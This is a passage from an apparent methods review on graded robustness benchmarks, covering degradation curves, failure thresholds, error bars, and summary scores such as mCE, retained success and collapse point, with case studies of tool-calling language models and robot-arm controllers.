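Many cases will remain that nobody has shown to be solvable or unsolvable. The simplest response is to exclude them. *SwordBench*, which compares methods for removing a chosen concept from an image model's internal representation, excludes all of ImageNet-C's level 5, arguing that the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. The paper illustrates this with example pictures but cites no test with people, such as the one by Shen and colleagues. "Often" also implies that some level-5 pictures are still recognisable, and excluding the whole level discards those too.

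Exclusion can also distort the results. *LIBERO-RIG* originally left out the 30 batches that its scripted controller had failed. This raised the scores of all four models, with bigger increases for the less robust ones, and reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 under changes in table height. It also removed some of the most informative conditions. In one, where the robot received commands at a quarter of the normal rate, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 2% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The final version counts every episode and publishes the results of the checks alongside the scores.

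Scoring the cases that may be unsolvable separately preserves their results without letting them decide the overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 41.7% of the severe cases in which Zheng and colleagues altered the tool's output. A quarter of those were evidence-loss cases, and all seven models together solved only one of these. Excluding them would raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to about 55%. Reporting both scores is much more informative than reporting either alone. If the models rank the same with and without the doubtful cases, the ranking doesn't depend on how anyone classifies those cases.

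Comparing the model with people is more expensive, but it is the most direct way to check whether severe cases can still be solved. In the tool tests of Ye and colleagues, people did far better than GPT-4 on the severe cases, so impossible tasks can't explain most of GPT-4's failures there. A fair comparison gives people the same information and the same pass mark as the model, and the evidence-loss audit met neither condition. A case that people fail may still be solvable, since models sometimes beat people on heavily damaged pictures. Whichever method testers choose, they should mark the doubtful cases before they see any model's score, so that the results can't influence which cases count.

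## What a degradation curve measures

A degradation curve is an average over many inputs, and its shape depends on how easily the model fails on each of them. As we blur a photograph more and more, a classifier might name it correctly up to some blur radius and incorrectly at every larger radius. The lowest severity at which a model fails on an input is that input's *failure threshold*, $T$.

If every input behaves like this photograph, accuracy at severity $s$ is the share of inputs with a threshold above $s$:

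$$\text{accuracy}(s) = P(T > s).$$

The drop between a milder level $s_1$ and a harsher level $s_2$ is then the share of inputs whose thresholds lie between them:

$$\text{accuracy}(s_1) - \text{accuracy}(s_2) = P(s_1 < T \le s_2).$$

An input's threshold is zero if the model gets it wrong without any perturbation, and beyond the end of the scale if the model still gets it right at the most severe level.

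Some tests record the threshold of each input directly. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) ranks the variables in an input by how much removing each one weakens the model's prediction. It then removes them in that order and records how many removals it takes to change the prediction. A test with three levels is coarser, because an input that passes mild and fails medium could have its threshold anywhere between the two. Allergy doctors have the same problem when they give a child increasing doses of milk protein until symptoms appear. *Double-blind placebo-controlled food challenges in children with alleged cow’s milk allergy* assumes each child's threshold lies between the last harmless dose and the first harmful one, and fits a cumulative curve to those intervals.

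Inputs differ in how easily a model fails on them. *When and How Severely* (2026) applied eight perturbations to clips used to test driving models. The model's output never flipped on 26.5% of the clips, and it flipped under all eight perturbations on 2.5%. If every clip were equally fragile and the eight outcomes were independent, fewer than one clip in a million would flip under all eight. But a clip's fragility under one perturbation correlated only moderately with its fragility under another, at about 0.35. A threshold therefore depends on both the input and the perturbation family, so an input that withstands heavy blur may still fail under light noise.

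### The worst-case version

Research on adversarial attacks has a close relative of this curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define the robustness curve of a classifier $f$ as

$$r(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \ne y\big),$$

where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. It plots the error rate against distance, so it rises where a degradation curve falls. The threshold of an input is its distance from the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, describe the curve as the distribution of these shortest distances. They also point out that exact distances are very hard to calculate for complex models, so researchers use attacks to find a lower bound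 on the true error.

A robustness curve can never fall as the distance grows, because every change allowed within a small distance is also allowed within a larger one. The curve from a graded test can fall, because each level gives the model a different input. For example, a model may get a photograph wrong when it is blurred at radius 4 but right when it is blurred at radius 8.

The shape of either curve also depends on how the tester measures severity. Göpfert and colleagues give an example with a curved boundary between two classes and a set of points that all have a straight-line distance of one unit from the boundary. The error jumps from zero to 100% at a single value when plotted against straight-line distance. If distance instead means the largest change in any one coordinate, the error for the same classifier and points rises in steps. A sudden jump in a degradation curve may therefore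 come partly from the severity scale and partly from the model.

### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose model A is asked the same 100 questions at each level, and once it fails a question, it also fails that question at every harsher level. *Retained success* is the success rate under perturbation divided by the success rate on clean inputs.

| Level | Correct | Lost since the level before | Retained success |
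|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | – | 100% |
| Mild | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Medium | 80 | 10 | 84% |
| Severe | 30 | 50 | 32% |

Five questions have a threshold of zero. Another 5 have thresholds between clean and mild, 10 between mild and medium, and 50 between medium and severe. The remaining 30 have thresholds above severe.

A tester who stopped at medium would report 84% retained success. That figure correctly counts the thresholds above medium but doesn't show how far above they are. The first three scores would have been the same whether model A went on to answer all 80 of the remaining questions at severe or none of them. Testing at the severe level shows that most of the 80 were closer to failure than the medium score could show.

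Levels are rarely evenly spaced, so the loss of 50 doesn't necessarily mean that thresholds are packed more densely between medium and severe. Where severity has a physical unit, we can correct for the spacing by dividing each loss by the width of its step. In the blur test by Vasiljevic and colleagues, VGG-16 lost 2.8 points between sharp images and radius 2, 6.6 between radius 2 and radius 4, and 20.5 between radius 4 and radius 8. Per pixel of radius, the losses are 1.4, 3.3 and 5.1 points. Thresholds do become denser as the blur grows, but the last loss is about three times the one before it mainly because the step is twice as wide. Scales without a unit, such as stacked changes to a tool's output, can't be corrected this way.

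### When inputs recover

Models sometimes fail on an input at medium and succeed on the same input at severe, so the drop between two levels is the number of new failures minus the number of recoveries. Model A went from 80 correct at medium to 30 at severe, which could mean 50 new failures and no recoveries, or 70 new failures and recoveries on all 20 questions it had missed at medium. The number of questions it got right at both levels could be anything from 10 to 30, and the curve would look the same.

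Recoveries are visible in a curve only when they outnumber new failures, which makes the curve rise. *LIBERO-RIG* has 304 curves with ordered severity levels, one for each combination of model, group of tasks and perturbation family. Of these, 222 never rise. Most of the others rise at some point but fall overall. For example, π0's success with a moved camera fell from 0.934 at the mildest level to 0.438 at the fourth, then rose to 0.480 at the fifth. There was no good evidence in any curve that a model did better at the harshest level than at the mildest. The largest such gain was 1.2 points, where one standard error is about 1 point.

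Chen and colleagues found a reversal that is much harder to dismiss. π0.5 completed 75.5% of its tasks with one irrelevant object in the scene, 82% with three and 93% with five. Six of the seven controllers succeeded more often with five extra objects than with one, and the seventh's success rate was only half a point lower.

Chen and colleagues list several possible reasons for reversals in general. Small ones can be chance. A perturbation may also interact with a particular task or help by accident, as a delayed command might if it kept the gripper from knocking something over. And a stronger perturbation can lead the robot into different situations from a weaker one, so the robot soon faces a different problem in each run. The researchers don't establish which of these reasons applies to the extra objects, and they suggest comparing matched episodes step by step to find out. Chance seems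 unlikely here, because π0.5's gain was large and most other controllers changed in a similar direction. More plausibly, something about the five-object scenes made them easier, in which case the number of objects is a poor measure of severity.

Zheng and colleagues attribute some reversals in their tool tests to the explicit failure messages in severe cases. When they disturbed the conditions in which a tool runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 95.8% of both clean and mild cases, 43.1% of medium ones and 55.6% of severe ones. The other six models all did worse at severe than at medium, so the messages helped only partially at best. With this type of disturbance, the correct response can also change with the level, because the agent has to report whether the call failed and whether to retry it. The task may therefore be easier in severe cases, which the threshold model doesn't allow for.

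A single input may not have a fixed threshold. Many language models generate text partly at random, so a model can pass a question on one run and fail it on another. The curve then shows the average chance of success at each level. Repeated runs are needed to tell whether a score of 50% means that the model always solves half the questions or that it solves every question half the time.

### Sampling error

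Chance also affects the height of the curve, since the tested inputs are a sample of those the model could meet. For $n$ independent trials with a success rate $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. At 50% success over 200 independent trials, the interval is about ±7 points. Nine of π0.5's 22 curves in the tests by Chen and colleagues rise at some step, but eight of them never rise by more than 4 points at a step. With 200 episodes per level, rises of that size are weak evidence that the harsher level was easier.

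The formula wrongly gives an error of zero when a model passes every trial. A model that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 200 independent trials without a failure, so a perfect score over 200 trials can't rule out a failure rate near 1.5%.

Small samples are especially unreliable for finding the first level at which a model fails. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) uses 20 trials for most of its levels and reports the first level at which accuracy drops below 95%, which takes only two wrong answers out of 20. A model that is right 97% of the time at every level has about a 12% chance of making at least two mistakes in any set of 20, so over ten levels it has a 72% chance of appearing to break somewhere. The paper flags borderline scores and gives confidence intervals, but its rule for the breaking point uses the raw score.

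### Comparing levels on the same tasks

Testing the same tasks at every level removes much of this uncertainty. A tester can subtract each task's score at one level from its score at another and calculate the error of those differences. With scores $a$ and $b$ at two levels, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{n}.$$

The last term is the benefit of pairing. If the same tasks tend to be hard at both levels, the covariance is positive and the error shrinks. Miller gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model at two levels.

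Model A fell from 90 correct at mild to 80 at medium. If 10 questions went from correct to incorrect and none went the other way, the paired estimate of the drop is 10 points, with a margin of error of 6. If 18 went from correct to incorrect and 8 went the other way, the drop is the same but the margin is about 10 points, no better than with two unrelated sets of questions. We would expect these counts of 18 and 8 if success at mild were unrelated to success at medium. A tester should therefore publish both counts, because the net drop alone doesn't determine the margin of error.

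*LIBERO-RIG* shows how much pairing can help. Average success drops slightly between the clean tasks and the mildest level, and the ratio of the two scores is 0.981, with an interval of 0.978 to 0.984. The loss is therefore almost certainly real for tasks like these, even though the intervals around the two scores overlap (0.913 to 0.948 and 0.897 to 0.929). A selection of easier tasks would have raised both scores together, which is why the shape of a curve can be estimated much more precisely than its height.

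Pairing assumes that the perturbation is the only difference between the runs. NORA, one of the models in *LIBERO-RIG*, doesn't use the robot's wrist camera, so moving that camera should have no effect on it. But 30 of 2,000 outcomes (1.5%) differed from the clean runs. *LIBERO-RIG* doesn't establish whether the software that applies the perturbation or small numerical variations caused this, and it doesn't interpret differences of that size.

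In the tests by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 97% of clean episodes, but in only 60.5% to 76% at the mildest level of each of the 22 perturbation families. Saving the camera image as a JPEG at quality 90, a slight change, lowered success by 22.5 points, while reducing the quality further to 50 lowered it by only another 6.5. Such large drops from such different, slight changes may mean that π0.5 is sensitive to almost any disturbance, or that the clean and perturbed runs also differ in some way unrelated to the perturbations. Running the perturbation software at zero strength would show which explanation is right. Until then, comparisons between the mild, medium and severe levels are more reliable than the drop from clean to mild.

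### Many trials on few tasks

The formulas above assume that trials are independent, but in most graded tests they aren't. The 200 episodes that Chen and colleagues ran at each level are 40 tasks with five attempts each. If a controller can't open a drawer, it will probably fail all five attempts. If the five attempts at each task always agree, there are only 40 independent results. The interval at 50% success then widens from ±7 points to about ±15, and a perfect score is consistent with failure on up to about 7% of similar tasks instead of 1.5%. The true uncertainty probably lies between these extremes.

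*LIBERO-RIG* reports average success of 0.767 over 168,000 episodes at the middle of its five levels. Treating the episodes as independent gives an interval from 0.765 to 0.769. The researchers instead resampled the tasks at random thousands of times, keeping each task's episodes together, and calculated the average each time. This gave an interval from 0.742 to 0.789, about twelve times as wide. For estimating success on similar tasks, the 168,000 episodes provided about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. Even the wider interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the method is less reliable with few tasks and each of the four groups contains only ten.

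Language tests have the same problem whenever several test items come from one source. For example, a model that can't solve one of the original maths problems used by Golsefid tends to fail its rewordings too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The methods are old, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for testing language models, provides both the paired and the grouped calculations.

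Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty that comes from randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. A tester with a fixed budget who wants to know how a model handles severe blur in general will therefore usually learn more from new photographs than from more runs on the old ones.

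## Scores that summarise a curve

A test with 20 perturbation families produces 20 degradation curves for every model, which is too many to rank models by, so researchers compress the curves into single scores. Each score omits some information about the curves, and two models that tie on one score can differ widely on another.

Suppose a second model, B, answers the same 100 questions as model A.

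| Level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 95 |
| Mild | 90 | 72 |
| Medium | 80 | 67 |
| Severe | 30 | 61 |

B loses 23 correct answers at the mild level and only 11 more after that, whereas most of A's losses come at the severe level.

### The mean over levels

The simplest score is the average accuracy over the $K$ perturbed levels:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\text{accuracy}(s).$$

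*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) ranks models that locate objects in pictures. It uses their mean score over 15 types of corruption, each at five levels. The mean uses all the data and needs no pass mark. But A and B both have a mean of 66.7, because A's leads of 18 points at mild and 13 at medium cancel its deficit of 31 at severe.

They cancel only because the mean weights the levels equally. If conditions in deployment were mild 80% of the time, medium 15% and severe 5%, A would average 85.5 and B 70.7. With shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, A would average 46.0 and B 63.3. The plain mean predicts performance only where the three levels are equally common, and testers rarely have evidence that they are. It also leaves out clean conditions, which may be more common than any of the three.

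Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, criticise earlier tests for treating all severities as equally likely. They point out that the severity of motion blur, for example, depends on how fast the camera or the scene is moving. They tested models that divide computer-generated scenes into separate objects, once with severities drawn evenly from a range and once with an uneven mix. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 as a perfect match. Under motion blur, the model SPAIR scored 47.0 with the even mix and 31.2 with the uneven one. Under lens distortion, the model SPACE beat GENESISv2 by 28.4 to 26.3 with the even mix but lost by 17.3 to 18.6 with the uneven one.

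Averaging over perturbation families raises the same problem. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 families equally, although ten affect the camera image and only two affect the robot's surroundings. The seven controllers keep 57.8% of their clean success on average. Weighting the five groups of families equally would raise this figure to about 60%.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

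Some perturbation families are harder than others at every level. Fog, for instance, often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for this in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet on the same type of corruption. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at level $s$ of corruption $c$, the *corruption error* of classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

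The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Within one type of corruption, this is still a plain mean over levels. A and B each make 100 errors over their three levels, so their corruption errors would be equal whichever reference model was used.

The reference model also affects how much each type of corruption counts towards mCE. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changes in brightness, so a one-point drop in a classifier's error lowers its mCE 1.6 times as much for brightness as for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference model would work, and that using one that is always wrong would make mCE an ordinary average error.

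A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The *relative corruption error* therefore subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

The two scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. On JPEG-compressed images, ResNet-50 was wrong about 47% of the time and AlexNet 61%, so ResNet-50's corruption error was 77. But compression added about 23 points to ResNet-50's clean error and only 17 to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error was 132. Averaged over all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50's corruption error was 76.7 and its relative corruption error was 105.0.

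Subtracting the clean error favours classifiers that do poorly on clean images. A classifier that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time at every severity level. Corruption adds nothing to its error, so it gets a perfect relative score of zero.

The relative score also weights corruptions more unevenly than mCE does. Brightness changes added 13 points to AlexNet's error and impulse noise added almost 49, so a point of extra error from brightness counts nearly four times as much as one from impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, had an average relative score of 117.9, but would have averaged about 110 without its score of 229 for JPEG compression.

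### Retained success

Retained success makes the adjustment by division:

$$\text{retained success}(s) = \frac{\text{accuracy}(s)}{\text{accuracy}(\text{clean})}.$$

To get a single figure, testers divide a model's mean score across levels by its clean score, which lets them compare models with different clean scores. The ratio is 70.2% for both A and B.

The share of accuracy a model retains can also make a weak model look good. *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from Taori and colleagues in which noise lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The first model retains 94% of its accuracy and the second 84%, but the second is more accurate with and without noise. The same thing happened, by a small margin, in the robot tests of Chen and colleagues. AVA-VLA beat OpenVLA-OFT on clean tasks (95.0% against 92.5%) and on perturbed ones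 (49.7% against 48.6%), but retained slightly less of its success rate (52.3% against 52.6%).

Guessing makes the distortion worse. Suppose a model scores 30% on clean four-option questions and 25% on perturbed ones. Its retained success is 83%, almost the same as model A's 84% at the medium level, although it now does no better than chance. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores before dividing gives a much fairer result of zero.

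Retained success can also favour a weaker model. If no input recovers, it is the share of a model's clean successes that survive the perturbation. A weak model's clean successes are probably the easier inputs, which may have higher failure thresholds, so the ratio compares the models on different questions. A tester can avoid this by calculating retained success only over inputs that both models get right without perturbation.

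The ratio can still be useful if it is reported with the two success rates. Chen and colleagues report all three, so readers can see both the proportional loss and how often the robot completes its task.

### Area under the curve

Testers can also plot accuracy against severity and measure the area underneath. With a finite number of levels, they usually join the points with straight lines. For levels at positions $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_K$, where $x_0$ is the clean baseline, the average height is

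$$\frac{1}{x_K - x_0}\sum_{s=1}^{K}(x_s - x_{s-1})\,\frac{\text{accuracy}(s-1)+\text{accuracy}(s)}{2}.$$

If the levels are evenly spaced, A scores 77.5 and B 72.3. The tie disappears because the two ends of the curve get half the weight of the points between them, which reduces the effect of A's poor result at the severe level.

The area is useful when severity has a meaningful unit and the tester has sampled it well, as Shen and colleagues did with visual change. With three named levels, the result depends on where the tester puts them on the axis. If mild, medium and severe were at 1, 2 and 8 units instead of 1, 2 and 3, the interval between medium and severe would dominate the area, and B would lead 67.1 to 63.4.

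Liang and colleagues test models that combine several kinds of data, such as pictures and sound, at noise levels from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They measure the area between each model's curve and that of a simple reference model, and call this area "relative robustness". Chen and colleagues use the same name for retained success, so the term's meaning depends on the paper.

A second version, "effective robustness", first shifts the reference curve so that both models start from the same clean accuracy. This treats the original gap in clean accuracy as one that should stay the same at every noise level. If the noise eventually destroys all the useful information, every model falls to chance, and a model that began 10 points ahead of the reference would count as 10 points worse than expected.

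### Stability

Golsefid gives more weight to correct answers on heavily changed inputs. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer to test $i$ and 0 for a wrong one, and $d_i$ is the measured change in its text, then

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, d_i}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

For unanswerable questions, $c_i$ can also take values in between. Suppose every mild question has a change of 0.1, every medium one 0.3 and every severe one 0.6. Model A's Stability is then 0.51 and B's is 0.64, because the severe level has six times the weight of the mild one. A model whose Stability is well below its plain accuracy fails mainly on the most altered texts.

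The weakness is that $d_i$ counts changed characters, regardless of meaning. The levels of conflicting instructions depend on their wording, yet a polite suggestion and a command claiming an administrator's authority count equally towards Stability if they change the text by the same amount.

### The collapse point

An engineer may care less about an average than about the level at which a model stops being usable. Golsefid's collapse point is the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the clean baseline:

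$$\text{collapse point} = \min\{\,s : \text{accuracy}(s) < 0.80 \times \text{accuracy}(\text{clean})\,\}.$$

If accuracy never falls that far, there is no collapse point. Golsefid chose 80% to represent moderate failure, and other values would be just as defensible. Whether A or B looks better depends on the value chosen.

| Threshold (share of clean baseline) | Lowest passing score | A collapses at | B collapses at |
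|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5 | Medium | Mild |
| 80% | 76 | Severe | Mild |
| 70% | 66.5 | Severe | Severe |
| 60% | 57 | Severe | Never |

At 80%, A seems much more robust. At 70% they tie, even though A answers 30 severe questions correctly and B answers 61, because the collapse point doesn't depend on how far a model's accuracy falls below the threshold. At 60%, B seems more robust.

Small errors in the scores can also change the result. At the 70% threshold, B passes the medium level by half a question. If B had answered 96 clean questions correctly instead of 95, the threshold would have risen to 67.2 and B would have counted as collapsing at medium. With a new set of 100 questions, B's medium score would fall below the threshold nearly half the time.

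A threshold based on the clean baseline is also easier for weak models to meet. In Golsefid's tests, phi4-mini's clean baseline was 72.3% and gpt-4o-mini's was 89.3%, so their thresholds were 57.8% and 71.4%. Under conflicting instructions, phi4-mini collapsed at level 4 and gpt-4o-mini at level 2. Yet gpt-4o-mini did better overall in that family, with a Stability of 0.69 against phi4-mini's 0.56.

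### Tolerance

*LIBERO-RIG* reports the last level a robot controller passes before its first failure, using the physical size of the disturbance at that level. For pass mark $m$,

$$\text{tolerance} = \max\{\,s : \text{accuracy}(j) \ge m \text{ for every level } j \le s\,\}.$$

An engineer can compare "5 cm" directly with how far a robot's base might move. The benchmark gives two versions, one with an absolute mark of 80% success and one with a relative mark of 90% of the controller's clean success. The two marks are equal for a controller with 88.9% clean success, and the relative mark is stricter for controllers above that and more lenient for those below it.

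When a robot's base is displaced, π0.5 tolerates 5 cm under the absolute mark and MolmoAct tolerates 1 cm. Under the relative mark, both tolerate 2 cm. But when the base moves 5 cm and turns 10 degrees, π0.5 succeeds about 85% of the time and MolmoAct about 63%. They tie under the relative mark because their success rates without any disturbance differ, at 96.9% for π0.5 and 84.5% for MolmoAct. The absolute mark is better for someone who needs a robot to finish its job, while the relative mark is better for studying how much a disturbance changes a controller's behaviour.

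Like the collapse point, tolerance can shift by a whole level because of a small difference in success rate. *LIBERO-RIG* puts an asterisk on any result decided by a success rate within two percentage points of the mark, and about a quarter of the results have one.

A high tolerance also doesn't show why a model was unaffected, and the other scores described here have the same limitation. NORA has the highest tolerance of the nine controllers for a twisted wrist camera because it doesn't use that camera. The researchers tested whether a disturbance affects a model's decisions by comparing controllers' first movements with and without false readings of the arm's position, while keeping the camera images identical. π0.5's first movement changed no more than it does between ordinary runs, whereas X-VLA's changed substantially.

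### What a report should include

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* requires three figures for each model: clean performance, the mean under corruption and the ratio of the two. These separate better clean performance from better resistance to corruption, but A and B would tie on all three. A report needs at least the following:

- **The clean score**, measured with the same software and on the same tasks. Retained success, relative corruption error and the collapse point all depend on it.
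- **The score at every level**, separately for each perturbation family. Readers can then apply their own weights and pass marks, which they can't do from a mean or a collapse point.
- **The exact parameters.** Another tester can reproduce a 9-pixel blur kernel but not "medium blur". *LIBERO-RIG* fixes the disturbance for every episode in advance and releases the values.
- **The number of cases at each level**, with distinct tasks and repeated runs counted separately, and the number of any cases left out.
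- **The uncertainty** of each level's score and of any summary score, with runs of the same task grouped together. If model A's questions are independent, its scores are roughly 95 ± 4, 90 ± 6, 80 ± 8 and 30 ± 9. For a collapse point or tolerance, the tester can resample the tasks many times and report how often each level comes out as the answer.

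## Tests in which performance falls level by level

Two large studies from 2026 give success rates at every severity level and for each kind of perturbation. Zheng and colleagues tested language models that call software tools, and *LIBERO-RIG* tested models that control a simulated robot arm. Average success falls at every level in both studies, but few of the individual curves look like the average.

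### Language models that call tools

Zheng and colleagues gave seven models 48 tasks, each of which requires a single call to one of 16 simulated tools. They applied 14 perturbation families, which they call subtypes, to every task at mild, medium and severe strength. With four sets of clean runs, this gave 2,208 records per model and 15,456 in total. The 14 families fall into four groups, according to which part of the call they perturb:

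- **the tool list:** unfamiliar names, vaguer descriptions, or neighbouring tools that look more alike
- **the user's request:** indirect wording, missing details, distracting context or contradictory instructions
- **the tool's output:** rearranged fields, missing evidence, wrong values or competing answers
- **the runtime conditions:** an unavailable service, conflicting results from several attempts, or unclear error messages

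The table gives the average success of the seven models.

| Perturbed part | Clean | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.841 |
| User's request | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.866 | 0.494 |
| Tool's output | 0.955 | 0.620 | 0.528 | 0.216 |
| Runtime conditions | 0.979 | 0.954 | 0.603 | 0.506 |
| All 14 families | 0.979 | 0.869 | 0.724 | 0.491 |

Performance in the bottom row falls at every level, somewhat faster as severity increases, and each drop has a different main cause. Damaged tool output accounts for almost nine-tenths of the loss between clean and mild. Between mild and medium, about half of the loss comes from runtime conditions, although they make up only three of the 14 families. Between medium and severe, the largest share comes from perturbed requests, which had caused little loss until then.

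A model's score in one group is also a poor guide to its score in another. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the second-highest average when the tool list changed (0.958) and the lowest when the output changed (0.319). GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest average for tool-list changes (0.856) but the third-highest for output changes (0.503). The perturbations explain only part of DeepSeek V4 Flash's low output score, because it scored 0.750 on the clean runs for that group, while every other model scored at least 0.979.

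### Why damaged output does more harm than a new name

If a tool has an unfamiliar name, the agent can still work out its purpose from the description and the parameters. Average success over the three levels was 0.930 with altered names and 0.927 with vaguer descriptions. In 89% of the failures in this group, the model had picked the wrong tool. Zheng and colleagues also tried a simple repair on 30 tasks with perturbed tool lists, putting a plain alias next to each altered name. GPT-5.4 mini solved 21 of the tasks before the repair and all 30 after it.

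An agent has much less other information to rely on when the output is damaged, because often only the output contains the answer. In this group, 92% of failures were wrong values, and almost none followed from an earlier mistake such as choosing the wrong tool.

Missing evidence is the hardest family, and many of its severe cases may have had no recoverable answer. But it doesn't explain the whole gap, because the other three output families still average about 0.56, compared with 0.69 for runtime conditions, the next-hardest group.

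Average success on rearranged fields was only 0.460. This result is more surprising, because the perturbation renames, reorders or regroups the fields but removes no information. Some of these failures may come from the marking, which requires the model to return the expected clean result. A model could fail for copying the right facts in the altered layout.

Results for the runtime conditions also suggest that models have trouble deciding which evidence to use. They correctly judged whether to retry a call 95% of the time and named the type of failure 92% of the time, but gave the right final result only 74% of the time.

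The gap between groups also depends on how the designers set the levels. Even severe changes to the tool list did less harm than mild damage to the output (0.841 against 0.620), but a harsher set of names could narrow the gap.

The absolute scores are less certain than the overall pattern. Each model's score for a group at one level comes from variants of the same 48 tasks, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Human annotators checked a sample of the automatic marks and agreed with them on success or failure in 89.5% of the 86 cases they could compare. That sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the error rate in the full test may be lower. The tools were simulated and needed only one call, whereas a deployed agent may face login failures, rate limits and long chains of calls.

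### A robot arm with altered hardware

*LIBERO-RIG* keeps the robot's tasks the same and changes one of 11 properties of its hardware or set-up, such as the position of a camera, the strength of the commands or the height of the table. The researchers ran nine models for 881,500 episodes, 500 for each combination of model, task group, property and level. Average success across eight of the models fell from 0.932 on the normal set-up to 0.914, 0.845, 0.767, 0.591 and 0.509 at levels 1 to 5. These averages exclude the ninth model, which had a version for only one of the four task groups.

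To find out whether any of these levels was harmless, the researchers used a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The tester chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and then needs evidence that the true loss is smaller. An ordinary significance test can't show that a level is harmless, because it may miss a real drop if there are too few episodes.

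The margin here was 5% of clean success, so retained success had to stay above 0.95. The researchers estimated a 95% interval by resampling the tasks and required the whole interval to lie above 0.95.

- **Level 1** retained 0.981 of clean success, and its interval starts at 0.978, so it passed.
- **Level 2** retained 0.907, with an interval from 0.896 to 0.916, so it failed. It would also have failed with a margin of 10%.

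Levels 3 to 5 failed by much more. The 5% margin is a convention, and an engineer whose robot handles glassware might want a stricter one.

The test applies to the average over all the models and properties, so a level that is nearly harmless on average can still greatly reduce one model's success. For example, level 1 of the camera-position change moves the main camera 5 degrees around the workspace and 5% nearer or farther away. On one group of tasks, this cut X-VLA's success from 0.978 to 0.376.

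The sharp drop between levels 3 and 4 partly results from how the designers numbered the levels. The models learned to send 20 commands per second, and the five levels of the command-rate change are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 per second, which are not in order of difficulty. At level 4, the rate is 5 per second, so each command acts for four times as long as in training and the arm overshoots. When the researchers replayed one sequence of eight commands at this rate, the arm moved 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. Average success at this rate was 0.153. Without the command-rate change, average success at level 4 would be about 0.64, and the last two drops would be about the same size.

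### Moved cameras and noisy position readings

At level 3, moving the main camera did the most harm, lowering average success to 0.448. Random noise in the arm's reported pose (the position and angle of its hand) did the least harm, with average success at 0.931, almost exactly the clean score.

Hidden objects can't explain all of the harm from moving a camera. In the worst camera conditions for one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in at most 13% of the episodes in which every object it needed was visible. There could be several reasons why noisy readings did no harm, and the researchers ran further checks to separate them.

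The researchers confirmed that the noise entered the data that the models receive. But NORA and MolmoAct don't use the reported pose at all, so their identical scores with and without the noise are no evidence that they can cope with a bad reading.

The researchers also tested whether the noise was too small to matter. In the main test, only the model receives the noisy reading, while the low-level controller that drives the joints uses the true one. They gave the same noise to the controller instead, using OpenVLA-OFT on one group of tasks with 100 episodes at each strength. With noise of 20 mm, success was 96% when only the model's reading was noisy and 47% when the controller's was. The noise was therefore large enough to cause many failures once it affected the arm's movements.

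Finally, the model might be locating the arm from the camera images. When the researchers replaced OpenVLA-OFT's pose readings with random or frozen values, its success rate on the same tasks stayed at 97%. That result supports this explanation, at least for that model and those tasks.

X-VLA was an exception because it uses the reported pose to choose its target positions. At level 5, with noise of 50 mm and 8 degrees, its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7%. A faulty sensor on a real robot would usually mislead both the model and the controller, so *LIBERO-RIG* understates the harm of such a fault.

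### A smooth average of steep and flat curves

OpenVLA-OFT shows how different the curves for a single model can be. Its success rate without perturbation was 0.97. The table gives its success rate under four of the changes, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

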